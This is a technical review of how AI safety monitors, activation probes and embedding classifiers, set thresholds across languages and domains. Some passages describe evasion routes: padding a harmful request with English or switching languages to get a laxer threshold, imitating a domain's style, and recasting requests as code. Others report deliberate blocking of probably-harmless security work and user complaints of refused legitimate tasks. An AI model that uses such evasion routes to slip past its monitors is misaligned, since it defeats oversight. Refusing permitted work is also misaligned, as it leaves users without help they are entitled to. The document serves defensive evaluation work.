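Verma and colleagues also tested their activation classifier, OMNIGUARD, on harmful requests rewritten as code. They used three published formats and put an equal number of harmless texts into the same formats. When trained only on ordinary English prompts, the classifier had an accuracy close to 50%, the level of chance. After they updated it with fewer than five examples, its accuracy was close to 100% in all three formats. The guard models in the comparison improved slowly when given examples in their instructions, although some had probably been trained on similar attacks.

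With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a monitor that gives every text the same verdict is right 50% of the time. A large score shift or a complete loss of separation could each produce that result. But the monitor recovered quickly with a handful of examples, so the activations must still contain the distinction between harmful and harmless texts, because a classifier can't learn a distinction that is missing from its input.

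That still leaves two explanations. The old scores may already have separated the groups, but with both on the same side of the threshold, or the groups may have differed along a direction that the old classifier didn't use. Verma and colleagues updated the classifier's weights as well as its threshold, so the recovery is consistent with either explanation. The AUC before the update would have distinguished between them.

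There are also reasons to expect less from this result outside the test. One is that each format surrounds every text with much the same code. Suppose the fixed code makes up 80% of the tokens. The averaged activations are then roughly

0.8 × (fixed code) + 0.2 × (text)

and the first term is the same for harmful and harmless items. On a linear score it shifts everything by a constant. The second term shrinks the gap between the groups to a fifth, but it shrinks the spread within each group equally, so they remain as separable as before. In real software the surrounding code differs from file to file, the first term varies, and the variation can swamp a gap that small. A few examples of one format may correct for that format and teach the classifier little about the next.

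The choice of harmless texts also makes the task easier, as it did with PolyRefuse. The harmful texts are instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, while the harmless ones are online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. A classifier could therefore learn to tell instructions from comments without recognising harm.

### Measured false alarms on coding and security work

The evidence is better for cybersecurity than for medicine, law or finance, because two companies have published false positive rates for monitors that read activations and are therefore embedding-based. These monitors are the Gemini probe with the ten-token window and Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. Each company also tested language models as text monitors. Every row below uses one fixed setting.

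| Monitor | Harmless coding flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.56% | 5.7% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K3, reading text | 0.03% | 2.9% | 24.5% |

Both probes flag harmless security requests about ten times as often as harmless coding. The ratio is even larger for the text monitors, so the difficulty comes more from the subject than from the use of activations. The two companies' rows aren't comparable because their test sets differ. Reflection's coding column also counts whole sessions, 3,217 of them from real users of coding assistants, and Kimi K3 had a separate threshold for that column.

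The Gemini result is close to a direct test of how a threshold set on ordinary text carries over to code and security work. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using short attacks and harmless prompts that had nothing to do with coding. It carried over well to code but much less well to security requests, such as asking how a well-known breach happened or asking for a review of code for weaknesses, even though the probe had seen similar requests in training. In harmless multi-turn conversations about security, the false-positive rate was 11.5%. Judging by the gaps between the published rates, the security sets contain only about 150 requests and 60 conversations, so these figures could easily be off by several points.

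A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but also lowers recall. When Alfano and colleagues moved from their looser setting to a stricter one, the share of harmless security requests that the Iris probe flagged fell from 5.7% to 2.0%, and recall fell from 79% to 68%. If the scores follow bell curves, reducing false alarms to 0.56%, the probe's rate on coding sessions, would lower recall to about half. As with the pharmacists' questions, a separate threshold for security work would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

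The rate of false alarms also varies with the source of the security conversations. Alfano and colleagues set the looser threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a mixed set of harmless conversations. On test data from the same sources, the overall rate was 5.4%, but it was 2.5% for synthetic conversations, 6.9% for conversations from deployment, and 9.6% and 19.3% for those from two outside suppliers. The last figure has a standard error of almost 9 points, but the differences among the other three are well beyond what chance would explain.

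The labels may make the monitor look better or worse than it is. Language models labelled the conversations passage by passage, and left a passage unlabelled when it was unclear how the company's policy applied. Leaving out these cases makes the monitor look better than it would in use. The team also read passages that the probe had flagged but the labels marked as harmless, in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. Many of these passages appeared to be harmful.

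### Anthropic's safety margin

Other large developers have activation monitors too. Alfano and colleagues list one from OpenAI and the first-stage probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That probe builds on *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

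Anthropic has written about false alarms from the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, but it has not said whether those classifiers read activations. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer.

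The only rate comes from the launch, before the new classifier, when Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks as well as false alarms. It is also an average over all users. If 2% of sessions were security work and the classifiers wrongly interrupted half of those, that would add only one percentage point to the total.

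In April 2026, SC Media reported more than 30 user complaints that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, had refused harmless work, including material for a security course and prompts in Russian. These complaints can't be used to calculate how often the model refused harmless requests without knowing how many such requests went through.

A false positive rate for security work also depends on what the company means to block. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It regards blocks on debugging, log analysis or fixing known weaknesses as likely errors. It deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, until it has better ways to verify who is asking. A category of low-risk work, such as finding weaknesses that other models can already find, falls between these, and Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of it. A request to review code for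 weaknesses counts as harmless in Google's test set, so flagging it is an error there, but under Anthropic's policy the same flag may be an intended part of the safety margin.

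## Can a separate threshold for each language or domain repair the errors?

An operator can replace the global threshold with one for each language or domain. To set them, the operator scores a sample of harmless texts from each group and takes the score that only 1% of them reach. If F_g(t) is the share of harmless texts in group g that score t or higher, then

t_g = the lowest t for which F_g(t) ≤ 1%

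and the monitor flags a text from group g when it scores t_g or more. The encoder, codebook and classifier stay as they are.

A single threshold set on the pooled texts of all groups doesn't control the false positive rate within each group, because the pooled rate is an average weighted by traffic. Suppose a service receives 500,000 harmless prompts in English and 100,000 in German, and its threshold flags 0.2% of the English prompts and 5% of the German ones. That makes 1,000 false alarms in English and 5,000 in German, or 6,000 out of 600,000 prompts. The overall rate is exactly 1%, which would meet a 1% target despite the 5% rate in German.

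Suppose also that harmful and harmless scores are 2.5 standard deviations apart in both languages, as in the invented English monitor of the first section. Recall is then 35% in English and 80% in German. Giving each language its own 1% threshold raises recall to 57% in English and lowers it to 57% in German, where users get a fifth as many false alarms as before.

The rule controls only the false positive rate. If d is the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, in standard deviations, and both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

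recall at a 1% false positive rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

This gives 57% when d is 2.5, 20% when it is 1.5, and 1% when it is 0. A monitor that can't distinguish harmful from harmless Amharic text at all would still meet its 1% target in that language.

### Watermark detectors: a good AUC and no recall

Direct tests on safety monitors are small. Alanova and colleagues measured how far the 1% threshold moves in three languages, and Aziz and colleagues reset thresholds with a few examples. The larger comparisons of global and separate thresholds come from related detectors, which also score each text and compare the score with a fixed value.

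One of these detects watermarks, statistical patterns that a language model leaves in its output so that software can recognise the text as machine-written. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking schemes on text from three families of open models in eleven languages. For each combination, they scored 500 watermarked and 500 unmarked texts. They then set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, once on the pooled unmarked text of all languages and once for each language.

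The table shows six of the 36 combinations of watermarking scheme and model tested. Base models continued a given sentence, while chat models answered prompts written by native speakers. Recall is the share of watermarked texts that the detector found, averaged over the languages.

| Scheme and model | AUC | Recall, global threshold | Recall, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, Gemma base | 0.986 | 0.0% | 79.9% |
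| XSIR, Qwen base | 0.978 | 21.5% | 79.4% |
| Unigram, Mistral base | 0.996 | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| XSIR, Qwen chat | 0.854 | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| Unigram, Gemma chat | 0.851 | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| DIP, Gemma chat | 0.823 | 19.6% | 20.5% |

In the first two rows, the global threshold was the problem. The scores separated the two kinds of text well within each language, and separate thresholds recovered most of the recall.

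Nemecek and colleagues also attribute the poor results with chat models mostly to calibration, because the AUC was above 0.5 in 197 of 198 cases. That standard is too low, because even an AUC of 0.85 gives a recall of only about 20% at a 1% false positive rate if the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. The detectors in the last three rows reach roughly that recall with separate thresholds. In 14 of the 18 combinations with chat models, separate thresholds raised average recall by less than five points, if at all.

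The failure in the first row had a simpler cause. Gemma wrote some texts in a different language from their prompts, and these raised the global threshold from 4.53 to 14.14. After the team removed them, the detector found 98.7% of the watermarked texts with a single global threshold, more than it had found with separate thresholds before the cleaning. A small share of odd texts can move a 1% threshold a long way. The same cleaning didn't help in the second row, where the languages really did differ. There the detector found 82% of watermarked texts in Hindi and 17% in English, so English isn't always the language a global threshold works best for.

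### Decision models: accuracy recovers, at a price

Other tests concern decision models, which are language models that choose among fixed options and give each a probability. An application accepts the top option if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a slower system. This threshold controls errors among accepted answers rather than the false positive rate, but transferring it between languages poses a similar problem.

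Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 such models in 14 languages. For each model they chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the same questions in other languages.

| Language | Accepted answers right, English threshold | English answers accepted, English threshold | Answers accepted, own 95% threshold |
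|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 93.8% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| German | 93.6% | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| Thai | 91.8% | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Tamil | 90.0% | 86.2% | 60.0% |

The share of wrong answers among those accepted doubles from 5% in English to 10% in Tamil. A threshold fitted to Tamil brings accuracy among accepted answers back to 95%, but the models then decide only 60% of Tamil cases by themselves. That share is so low because right and wrong answers are also harder to tell apart in Tamil, where the AUC is 0.853, compared with 0.895 on the English versions of the same questions.

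The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was largest in Swahili on the safety tasks, in which models judge whether a request is harmful or a text is toxic. Accuracy was 15 points lower than in English, but the models' average confidence was only three or four points lower. On the Swahili version of RTP-LX, the collection of toxic prompts that earlier tests of guard models used, accuracy was 37 points lower than the 57% in English.

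Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested commercial decision models from three companies on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, every model handled a larger share of requests in English than in any other language. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It had interpreted many of the requests it handed off correctly. Even among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

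In a smaller set of 150 requests, the threshold that kept gpt-6-luna's errors at or below 5% ranged from 0.44 in one language to 0.94 in another. Part of that range is noise, since the threshold for English was 0.52 on all 150 requests but 0.74 when Yao and colleagues fitted it on 83 of them. Separate thresholds also didn't make the service equal. When the researchers fitted each language's threshold to the same 5% error rate on the larger set, the models still handled a share of requests 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the other languages on average.

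The clearest example of a good average hiding a poor result comes from an older, simpler kind of classifier. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) describes a model that uses word and letter patterns to sort news in 16 languages spoken in Africa into seven topics. The model keeps every topic whose probability reaches a threshold, and assigns a label only if exactly one topic is left. Vangala and Vangala set the threshold to keep the correct topic 90% of the time. A single threshold for all the languages kept it 90.2% of the time overall, but 77.5% of the time for Somali and 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. With a separate threshold for each language, the rate was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language.

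Here too, separate thresholds sent many more items to people where the model was weak. The share of Somali articles passed to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. In a second test, the model classified the mood of tweets, including some in Oromo, a language it had not been trained on. With the pooled threshold, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets itself and got about a third of those right, no better than guessing among three options. A separate threshold met the 90% target by passing 96.8% of Oromo tweets to people. In such a language, a safety monitor with a 1% limit on false alarms would let nearly everything through, which would be harder to notice than a rise in items sent to people.

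### Subtracting a language's average score

OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier built on sentence embeddings, is the system in this group closest to an embedding-based safety monitor. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe it as part of a Meta translation project covering 1,600 languages. They use it to check whether a translation is more toxic than its source, which requires comparing scores between languages.

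To do so, they first compute the average score μ_l of harmless sentences in each language l and subtract it:

corrected score = z − μ_l

where z is the classifier's output before it becomes a number between 0 and 1. A global threshold t on the corrected score is the same as a threshold of t + μ_l on the original one, so the subtraction is a way of giving each language its own threshold. It needs far less data than finding the top 1% of scores, because an average is much easier to estimate than an extreme.

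However, the subtraction corrects only a shift in the average. Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1 in English and 1.3 in another language. After the subtraction, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts in English and 3.7% in the other language. Alastruey and colleagues deal with this by adding a separate threshold for each pair of source and target languages, set at the increase in toxicity score that only 5% of harmless translations exceed. They flag a translation only if its toxicity probability is also above 0.20, so that tiny changes between two harmless texts don't count.

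Calibrating a language's threshold and scores requires harmless sentences in that language, which were available for 207 languages at the time of the test. The remaining languages, which have the least data, get a global threshold and uncorrected scores, so any difference between languages' averages directly affects the result.

### Margin scoring

Researchers who search the web for translated sentences met the same problem years ago and found a solution that needs no language labels. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, compare each similarity with the similarities of a sentence's other near neighbours:

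score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ((a(x) + a(y)) / 2)

Here a(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, a(y) is the same average for y, and k is usually 4. A score well above 1 means x and y are much more similar to each other than they are, on average, to their nearest neighbours.

The paper's example shows why this helps. The table uses only the neighbours of the French sentence, which simplifies the formula to cos(x, y) / a(x).

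| French sentence | Four nearest English sentences | Average | Best match divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of farm products | 0.818, 0.817, 0.814, 0.808 | 0.814 | 1.00 |
| "We can safely ignore them" | 0.737, 0.499, 0.498, 0.488 | 0.556 | 1.33 |

The best match for the first sentence is a wrong one about different crops, and the best match for the second is a correct translation. No cosine threshold accepts the right pair and rejects the wrong one, but many thresholds on the ratio do. In a standard test of finding English-German translation pairs in large collections of sentences, margin scoring raised F1 from 77.0% to 94.8%.

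A codebook of attacks differs from a collection of web sentences in one important way. Popular jailbreaks circulate in dozens of slightly altered copies, and a codebook may contain many of them. In this invented example, the neighbours are codebook entries:

| Prompt | Four nearest entries | Average | Best match divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New copy of a known jailbreak | 0.92, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
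| Harmless question | 0.70, 0.56, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

The jailbreak gets the lower score because it resembles many known attacks. Artetxe and Schwenk acknowledge that their method penalises sentences with many paraphrases, but argue that such cases are rare and that losing them does little harm. That is reasonable for translation mining, but with a codebook it would mean missing the best-known attacks. Plain margin scoring therefore suits a codebook only after the operator has merged near-duplicates into single entries.

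Another option is to take the neighbours from a collection of harmless texts and subtract instead of dividing:

margin(x) = (similarity to the nearest attack) − (average similarity to the k nearest harmless texts)

If the harmless texts are in the same language as the codebook, translating the prompt should lower both terms by about the same amount, so the difference should stay about the same. If they are in the prompt's language, the shared language raises only the second term, and harmful prompts look safer than they are. The subtraction would also remove some of the effect of topic, which changing the threshold cannot do. For example, a pharmacist's question is close to poisoning requests, but also to other pharmacists' questions. This variant is an untested suggestion for codebooks, though it resembles Qiu and Li's prototype detector, which also compares a text with both harmful and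 harmless examples.

### How many texts each group needs

If an operator tests a threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts and gets 10 false alarms, the 95% interval for the true false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With one false alarm in 100 prompts, the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which is wide enough to include both the English and the German rate in the example at the start of this section. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 percentage points either side of 1% takes about 9,500 prompts. An operator with 50 languages would need 50,000 harmless prompts to test each language's threshold on even 1,000, and 200,000 if each language had separate thresholds for four domains.

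Vangala and Vangala found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough for a 90% target. A 1% limit is harder because so few texts determine it.

When Yao and colleagues fitted separate thresholds to a 5% error rate, the error on new requests exceeded 5% in about half of the cases, even with 500 labelled requests per language. If a threshold is fitted to just meet a limit, the error on new requests is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. More labels therefore made little difference to how often the error exceeded 5%, although they do make the typical overshoot smaller.

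The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If an operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores, there is a 46% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%. Using the fifth-highest score reduces this chance to 3%, but lowers the invented English monitor's expected recall from about 57% to 47%. With only 100 harmless texts, setting the threshold at the highest score still leaves a 37% chance that the rate is above 1%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 299 texts.

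Yao and colleagues tested a formal version of this caution. Their procedure starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, as long as they can rule out an error rate above 5% with 90% confidence. With 150 labels per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 30% and 27% of cases for two of the models. With 300 labels, those figures rose to 63% and 55%. For gpt-6-luna, it found one in only 18% of cases with 500 labels.

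Operators can save labelling work by setting the threshold on ordinary traffic and treating all of it as harmless. This hardly changes the threshold when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, but when one in 100 is, harmful prompts take up about half of the top 1% of scores. The threshold then ends up too high, and recall in the invented English monitor drops from 57% to 48%. An operator who collects the sample during a wave of attacks would set the threshold too high to catch those attacks.

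### Choosing the right threshold for a prompt

Separate thresholds work only if the system can identify a prompt's language or domain. Vangala and Vangala point out that software for identifying languages is weaker in low-resource languages. In the first section's invented example, mistaking a harmful prompt in the lower-scoring language for English cuts the chance of catching it from 57% to 33%. Mistaking a harmless English prompt for one in the lower-scoring language raises the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 4.5%.

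Occasional random errors in labeling a prompt's language barely affect the averages, but attackers can cause these errors deliberately. They can surround a request with enough English that the software labels the whole prompt as English, or switch languages halfway. Many ordinary users also mix languages, so a single label doesn't describe their prompts. The operator can divide a prompt into passages and apply each passage's own threshold, or use the lowest threshold of all the languages present. Both methods catch more harmful prompts but also cause more false alarms.

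Domains are harder to tell apart than languages. A question about the tax treatment of a drug trial, for example, belongs to medicine, law and finance. Users can also imitate a domain's style, so if pharmacists' questions get a higher threshold because they cause so many false alarms, anyone who writes like a pharmacist gets it too. We found no published comparison of global and per-domain thresholds for an embedding-based safety monitor, so the evidence for per-domain thresholds is indirect, such as the lower rate at which some guard models flagged both harmful and harmless legal text.

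The monitor needs a default for prompts in languages that have no threshold of their own. The Oromo tweets are a reason to send these prompts to a slower check rather than apply the global threshold.

### Equal false alarms or equal recall

When harmful and harmless scores are farther apart in one group than in another, an operator usually can't give both groups the same false positive rate and the same recall. For example, the scores might be 2.5 standard deviations apart in English but only 1.5 in Swahili.

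| Invented policy | English false positives | English recall | Swahili false positives | Swahili recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positives | 1% | 57% | 1% | 20% |
| Equal recall, by lowering the Swahili threshold | 1% | 57% | 9% | 57% |
| Equal recall, by raising the English threshold | 0.04% | 20% | 1% | 20% |

The first policy leaves four fifths of harmful Swahili prompts undetected. The second gives Swahili speakers nine times as many false alarms as English speakers. The third equalizes recall only by lowering it in English, and does not improve the monitor in Swahili.

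OmniTOX's AUC ranged from 0.664 in one language to 0.972 in another. If the scores of toxic and non-toxic sentences follow bell curves of equal width, thresholds that give every language a 5% false positive rate would catch about 15% of toxic sentences in the worst language and 85% in the best. Most of the 30 languages had fewer than 250 test sentences, so chance accounts for some of the range in AUC.

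Flags can be more reliable in one language than in another even when the error rates are equal. In the first section's example, only one flag in 19 was correct because just one prompt in 1,000 was harmful. In a language where one prompt in 100 is harmful, more than one flag in three would be correct at the same error rates. Reviewers who learn to distrust flags in one language may overlook the correct ones.

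Which policy is fairer depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the user, false alarms block people who did nothing wrong, and there is a strong case for keeping the false positive rate equal across languages. If it only triggers a second check, a higher false positive rate in Swahili uses some extra computing time, and the second policy looks much better.

### Translated calibration texts

The quickest way to get harmless texts in 50 languages is to have a language model translate English ones, but a finding by Du and colleagues is a reason for caution. They tested 25 models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and clearly higher in 12. On a Tamil reading test, the models scored 15.3 points below their English accuracy with the human translation and 6.2 points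 below with the language model's.

Du and colleagues suspect that a language model's translations stay closer to the English wording than human translations do. If so, the model's translations probably also score higher against an English codebook than native text does. A threshold set on them would then be too high for native text, and the monitor would miss more harm. The same effect may explain an odd result in their safety tasks, where models lost 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, because people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones.

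Text originally written in the other language can also be harder than text translated from English. Yao and colleagues compared 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages with human translations into English. The models handled the English versions more often by 25 to 33 percentage points, counting only requests they got right in both. The gap was 8.6 to 11.7 points in the main test, where English was the original, although the two tests also used different languages and requests.

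Thresholds set on native text can still miss their target if that text comes from a different source than the text being monitored. Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on one published portion of a tweet collection and tested them on another. The options kept included the right answer for only 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets, against a target of 90%. When they mixed the two portions and divided them at random, the shortfall disappeared. Calibration texts should therefore come from the service's own traffic wherever possible.

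### Auditing a monitor by group

An audit starts with the monitor as it runs, including its language labels and current thresholds. For each language and domain, the auditor needs harmful examples, harmless texts on the same topics, and harmless texts from real traffic. With a hundred harmful examples, the auditor can estimate a recall of 57% only to within about ten percentage points.

People who know the language should decide the labels. In the joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), people and a language model both graded the answers, and the human verdict counted whenever they disagreed. The testers concluded that subtle harms still need human judges. The labels must also follow the operator's own rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives examples of benchmark prompts that the guard model's developers think are wrongly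 labeled "harmful", such as a request for a plan for world domination.

The auditor then calculates four numbers for each group: the false positive rate and recall at the current threshold, recall at the group's own 1% threshold, and the AUC. If recall is low at the current threshold but recovers at the group's own, the scores have shifted. If it stays low, the scores don't separate harmful texts from harmless ones well enough. When a group's threshold looks far out of line, the auditor first checks the highest-scoring harmless texts, since mislabelled or stray texts can cause this.

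When an auditor compares many groups, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a monitor's actual false positive rate is 1% in each of 50 languages. If the auditor tests 1,000 harmless texts per language, the worst measured rate will typically be about 1.7% and the best about 0.4%. Yao and colleagues allow for this by widening their intervals until there is a 95% probability that all 50 comparisons with English hold at once. Nemecek and colleagues summarise the differences by counting the languages whose recall is less than 80% of the best language's, whichever language that is, so they don't have to assume that English is best served.

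Developers can run a smaller version of the audit during training. The HaloGuard team tracked false alarms on a multilingual test and missed harm in English. When the misses fell and the false alarms rose, they inferred that the model had learned to flag text too readily, and changed the training data. One error they tried to prevent was the model giving text a higher harm score simply because it was in a non-Latin script.

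An audit is no longer valid once the model that produces the scores changes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of research with Google's toxicity scorer. The scorer gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Google retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts, the number above the toxicity threshold had fallen by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to have fixed versions and published results for every language. An operator who rents an embedding model from another company needs the same guarantees, because an unannounced update can invalidate every threshold.

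## Does it help to translate the input, change the embeddings or retrain the monitor?

When separate thresholds aren't enough, the operator has to improve the score itself. The options are to translate every prompt into English before scoring it, edit the embeddings so that they carry less information about the language, or retrain the monitor on several languages.

### Translating into English first

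Translation lets an operator use an English monitor, often the best one available, on any language the translator handles. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on online comments in 17 languages, written by people and labelled by people for toxicity. For each language, the team compared the best combination of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifier that reads the original text. The table gives AUCs for eight languages.

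| Language | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Original text, classifier trained on similar data | Translated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat classifiers trained on similar comments in the target language less often, in three of seven languages, so it is less useful to an operator who already has one.

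Four of the 13 languages in which translation did better shouldn't count. They are among six languages, Hebrew and five Indian languages, in which both methods had AUCs below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The five Indian languages come from a single dataset, so reversed labels or some other fault in the data is a more likely cause than weak classifiers. Without these six, translation does better in nine of ten languages and worse only in Arabic.

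The comparison also favours translation because the team chose the best combination after seeing the test results, and translation had more combinations to choose from. For example, only one of the classifiers supported Thai, while the team could pair each translator with four classifiers that supported English. When both approaches used the same classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although that count includes the six doubtful ones.

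The advantage of translation grew with translation quality and with the amount of web text in the language, so translation helps least in the languages that most need help. The AUCs also don't show whether one threshold would work for translations from every language, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that the type of translation affects a model's confidence.

Translating with a language model can be slow because the model generates its output one token at a time. *Translate, then Detect* gives no timings, but at an illustrative 100 tokens per second, a 200-token prompt would take two seconds to translate, compared with about 38 milliseconds for Ahmed and colleagues' entire monitor.

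### Translators that refuse or soften

A language model with safety training may refuse to translate a harmful text. The classifier then scores the refusal instead of the text, and the refusal may look harmless. The Meta team reduced this problem by training Llama 3.1 8B further on translation. In a hand-checked sample, the retrained model translated every comment the original model had refused. The extra training raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text, but could lower it in low-resource languages.

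*HaloGuard 1.0* reports the same trouble with translating training data. Translators typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and a keyword filter missed a refusal written in Swahili. *HaloGuard 1.0* replaced the filter with a codebook of 16 standard refusals, using BGE-M3 embeddings and a global threshold of 0.72. Refusals in many languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61. The gap of 0.24 between these ranges is several times larger than the 0.04 to 0.06 by which translation moved the thresholds in Alanova and colleagues' main test of the same encoder. A global threshold can therefore work when the texts to catch are all worded much alike, as refusals are, but the wording of harmful prompts varies more.

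Translations that soften a harmful prompt are harder to detect. The HaloGuard developers used a second language model to check whether each harmful prompt kept its intent in translation. In an Amharic trial, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. An operator who translates prompts in these languages can't rely on such a checker either.

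### Removing the language from an embedding

Kim and colleagues built LANGSAE EDITING to correct the search bias that filled the results for Chinese questions with irrelevant Chinese passages. It edits embeddings after the encoder has produced them, without changing the encoder.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Here, 1,024 numbers become 262,144, of which at most 4,096 are not zero. Each position in the long list tends to respond to one feature of the text. Kim and colleagues took texts in ten known languages and measured how often each position was active:

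p(i, l) = share of texts in language l in which position i is not zero

A position that is active in at least 99.9% of Chinese texts, whatever they are about, probably reflects the language more than the meaning. The method edits a Chinese embedding by setting these positions to zero, rebuilding the embedding and rescaling it to length 1. The main version also removes positions that are almost always active in several languages.

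The table shows the share of each question's ten correct passages, one per language, that appeared in the top 20 search results.

| Language of the question | Original embeddings | Edited embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.5% | 68.2% |
| Japanese | 47.7% | 70.1% |
| Arabic | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Hindi | 33.3% | 41.0% |
| English | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Russian | 17.9% | 19.6% |
| Average of all ten | 49.6% | 62.8% |

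Rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything gave an average of 50.2%, so the gain comes from the removal. Editing takes 0.04 milliseconds per text, about a twentieth of the time it takes to compute the embedding. At that speed, an operator could edit Alanova and colleagues' whole codebook in under a second. But the system has to know each text's language, so misidentifying the language would affect the scores.

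Kim and colleagues tested the method only on search and reported no safety scores. In the simple model that splits an embedding into a meaning part and a language part, perfect editing would reduce the score to the product of the two meaning parts. Scores would no longer shift between languages, so a global threshold would be more reasonable, but harmless questions on harmful topics would still score high.

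Editing the embeddings may also remove some of the information that identifies harm. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that harm and language overlap in the activations of some language models, and the same could be true of embeddings. Removing positions that are active in nearly all texts probably changes the similarity between unrelated texts, which would make every old threshold wrong. A direct test would repeat the codebook experiment with edited embeddings and check whether the 1% thresholds for English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic move closer together without lowering recall. The method would need to be extended before it could be used on Yoruba or Khmer, because it covers only ten languages, all with plenty of text.

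### Grouping jailbreaks across languages

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained the encoder itself in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*. To build their detector, MLJailDe, they started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. A language model translated each prompt into ten languages, three times per language, and translated the results back. The team discarded translations whose meaning had changed and jailbreaks that no longer drew a harmful answer. This left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including the English originals.

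Training then pulls prompts with the same label together, whatever their language. If z_i is a shortened embedding of prompt i, rescaled to length 1, its training error is

error(i) = −average over p of log( e^(z_i · z_p / 0.1) / sum over a of e^(z_i · z_a / 0.1) )

where p runs over the prompts in the batch with the same label as i, and a over all the others in the batch. The error falls as jailbreaks move closer to other jailbreaks and away from harmless prompts. A second term trains a classifier on the embeddings and gives extra weight to the jailbreaks, which are fewer.

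The published F1 of 98.5% is the best of five runs, which averaged 97.3%. Ordinary training of the same encoder on the same translated data reached 96.8%, and ordinary training on English alone reached 63.5%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having examples in the other languages. The grouping may add a little, but 96.8% lies within the 95% interval for the average of the five runs.

The test data closely resemble the training data. Jiang and colleagues took 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts from the same English collection as the training data and translated them into the same ten languages, using Google Translate and checking the results by hand. The best run falsely flagged about one of the 330 harmless texts. That result matches the detector's peak on the test set, which it reached after 11 passes through the training data. Two passes later, precision had dropped to 84.3%,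 which means about 61 false alarms, and the false positive rate had risen from 0.3% to 18%. The best result therefore needs to be checked on separate data before anyone relies on it.

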